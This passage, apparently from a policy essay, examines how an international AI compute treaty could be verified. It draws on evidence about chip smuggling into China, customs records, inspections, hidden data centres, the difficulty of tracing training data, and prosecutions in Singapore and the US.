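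China's figure is more than six times Malaysia's, which suggests smuggling but doesn't prove it. The two customs services might count goods in transit differently, and most discrepancies in reported chemical transfers have innocent causes. But other evidence also suggests smuggling. Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026) reports that customs officers at Kuala Lumpur's airport intercepted 30 servers on 15 October. The shipper had declared them as electric components. Officials linked the shipment to a group behind five smuggling attempts, including one in June that involved 72 servers.

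The comparison was possible because China had little reason to hide the imports. Selling the restricted chips is legal there, as Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) notes, so importers could probably describe them accurately to Chinese customs. A treaty that limited China's computing power would give it a reason to hide them. If Chinese officials recorded the servers as something else, both countries' figures would be low and would match. Falsifying records this way would be easy for a cheating state once smugglers had deceived the exporting country.

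Tracking chips from the factory would make cheating harder, because the cheating state would need either false records in several countries or chips it made itself. China's own chip production is still limited. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

Records are better at showing that chip smuggling happens than at showing how much there is. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took chips equivalent to between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a middle estimate of 660,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI's model allows for anything from 10% to 80%. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, says its findings from open records "almost certainly understate" the number of diverted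 chips.

### Inspection, and what chips and data leave behind

Inspectors can do more when they have a figure to check. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by late 2025, according to press reports that Epoch AI cites. Nvidia counted about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Comparing the two figures gave investigators a specific gap to ask about, though the other 50,000 or so may have an innocent explanation and Singapore's investigation of the company continues.

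According to Baker and colleagues, inspectors must check both that declared computing took place as the company described and that no undeclared computing took place. Existing records would help with declared runs. Cloud companies already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic for billing and other purposes, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). Software has used such measurements to identify AI training with 95% accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it against a company that disguises its work.

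Ansari also points out that the EU and US thresholds for computing power rely on figures that companies report themselves, with no independent way to check them. For treaties, Ansari suggests equipment that shows when someone has tampered with it, as the IAEA's seals do, because no device can resist a determined state forever.

A state that expected inspections at its declared sites would have to run forbidden work at a hidden one, which is expensive. Suppose that it conceals 120,000 chips, each sustaining 3.5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, and runs them for 90 days. These inputs are also invented. The hidden site could perform

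120,000 × (3.5 × 10¹⁴) × (7.776 × 10⁶ seconds) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP,

more than three times the invented treaty's limit. Press reports value Megaspeed's imports at $4.6 billion or more, or about $34,000 a chip. At that price, the hidden chips would cost about $4 billion, more than the whole gap between the Chinese and Malaysian figures. If each chip needed 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, the site would draw about 170 megawatts. Ansari notes that infrared images can reveal undeclared data centres by their heat.

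None of this makes detection certain. If each were equivalent to an H100, 120,000 hidden chips would be less than a fifth of Epoch AI's middle estimate of the number smuggled into China, and outsiders do not know where many of those smuggled chips are. A power reading cannot distinguish AI training from climate modelling, and Ansari found no published study of how often such monitoring raises a false alarm. Even so, sales records, customs forms, electricity bills or satellite images could expose a state that hid that many chips.

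A dataset leaves almost no comparable records. In March 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) describes, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of training data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips there and take the models home. The drives held more than 80 terabytes, according to Zuhair, a writer for the technology site Wccftech. The Malaysian government was still verifying the reports that June. A customs officer who opened the luggage would have seen ordinary hard drives, and data sent over the internet would not have passed through customs at all.

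According to Ansari, computing power is easier to govern than data because outsiders can detect it, suppliers can refuse to sell it, and officials can measure it. Anyone can copy a dataset at almost no cost, and its size reveals little about its contents. A verifier could rerun part of the training on the declared data and check whether the result matched. But Baker and colleagues list detecting data designed to pass such a check among the problems still to solve.

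Verifying claims about training data would therefore depend more on statements that the law compels from the company and its staff than verifying claims about chips would. If the home state does not want the truth, other governments have few alternatives. They might still learn something if the data came from abroad, because a foreign publisher or data broker keeps a copy of the contract, which its government can demand to see. A treaty that limits computing power would be easier to check than one that bans training on certain kinds of data, such as research on dangerous viruses.

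### Action by another country

A cheating state cannot easily fake a prosecution in another country, though it can try to prevent one. Outlook India's *Restricted AI Chips, Third-Country Routes* reports that Singapore, for example, does not enforce American export controls but prosecutes fraud under its own laws. Its police have charged four people and four companies over alleged false claims to suppliers, including Dell, that firms in Singapore would be the servers' final users. In October 2026 American prosecutors separately charged a computer supplier's owner with conspiring to smuggle more than $300 million worth of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore. They allege that the purchases involved false documents about the final users. No court has yet ruled on the charges.

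Singapore could act because lying to a supplier was an offence under its own law, whatever it thought of the American rules. An AI treaty could create the same basis for action by requiring chip suppliers and data-centre owners to file declarations in their own countries too. A company that wanted to hide a model it had trained abroad would then have to deceive two governments, and a home state that wanted to protect it would have to persuade the other government to ignore the lie. Saudi Arabia's threat to Britain shows that such pressure can succeed, but it damages relations and risks becoming public.

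The second country might prosecute to hurt a competitor, so other governments would need to see the evidence before treating a charge as proof that the home state had lied. Prosecutors abroad would also have little to investigate if a company used domestic chips, domestic data and its own data centre.

### Reasons to enforce and reasons to shield

Some governments would enforce an AI law without outside pressure. A government has reason to know what its companies are building, especially if a model could threaten its security. It also has reason to fear accidents like the attack on Hugging Face, and a government that learned of one early could warn others.

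Reciprocity gives states another reason to file honest declarations. If a state files false ones, others could respond by cheating or leaving the treaty, and it would then know less about its rivals' training runs. But this deters only a government that expects to be caught soon, and most of the deceptions in the table lasted for years.

The reasons to shield a company are often more immediate. The company may earn large export revenues, as BAE did, or the military may want its model. Officials who failed to notice a violation may not want to admit it. The government would benefit from a hidden training run within months, while a later government might face the consequences of exposure.

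A government that wants to control its companies may still lie to other states. It could demand true figures from a developer, punish anyone who lied to it, and then send false figures abroad. Its domestic enforcement record would look excellent, and its detailed knowledge would help it keep the false account consistent. The enforcement record is therefore better evidence that companies tell their government the truth than that the government passes it on. Trade records, inspections and foreign prosecutions are more direct evidence of the government's honesty with other states, because other governments control at least part of that evidence.

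Outside pressure can give some states more reason to enforce their laws. Malaysia introduced permits for AI chips in 2025 because Washington pressed it to, and its customs officers have since made seizures. China has no reason to enforce an American rule designed to restrict it. A treaty China had helped write would give it more reason to cooperate, but no foreign government could press China or the United States as easily as Washington pressed Malaysia.

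The evidence other governments ask for should also depend on the duty, since a government has less to gain by hiding an accident than by hiding a military training run. They could reasonably accept a state's incident reports based on its law and regular reviews, but ask for inspections and chip records before believing its figures for the largest training runs.
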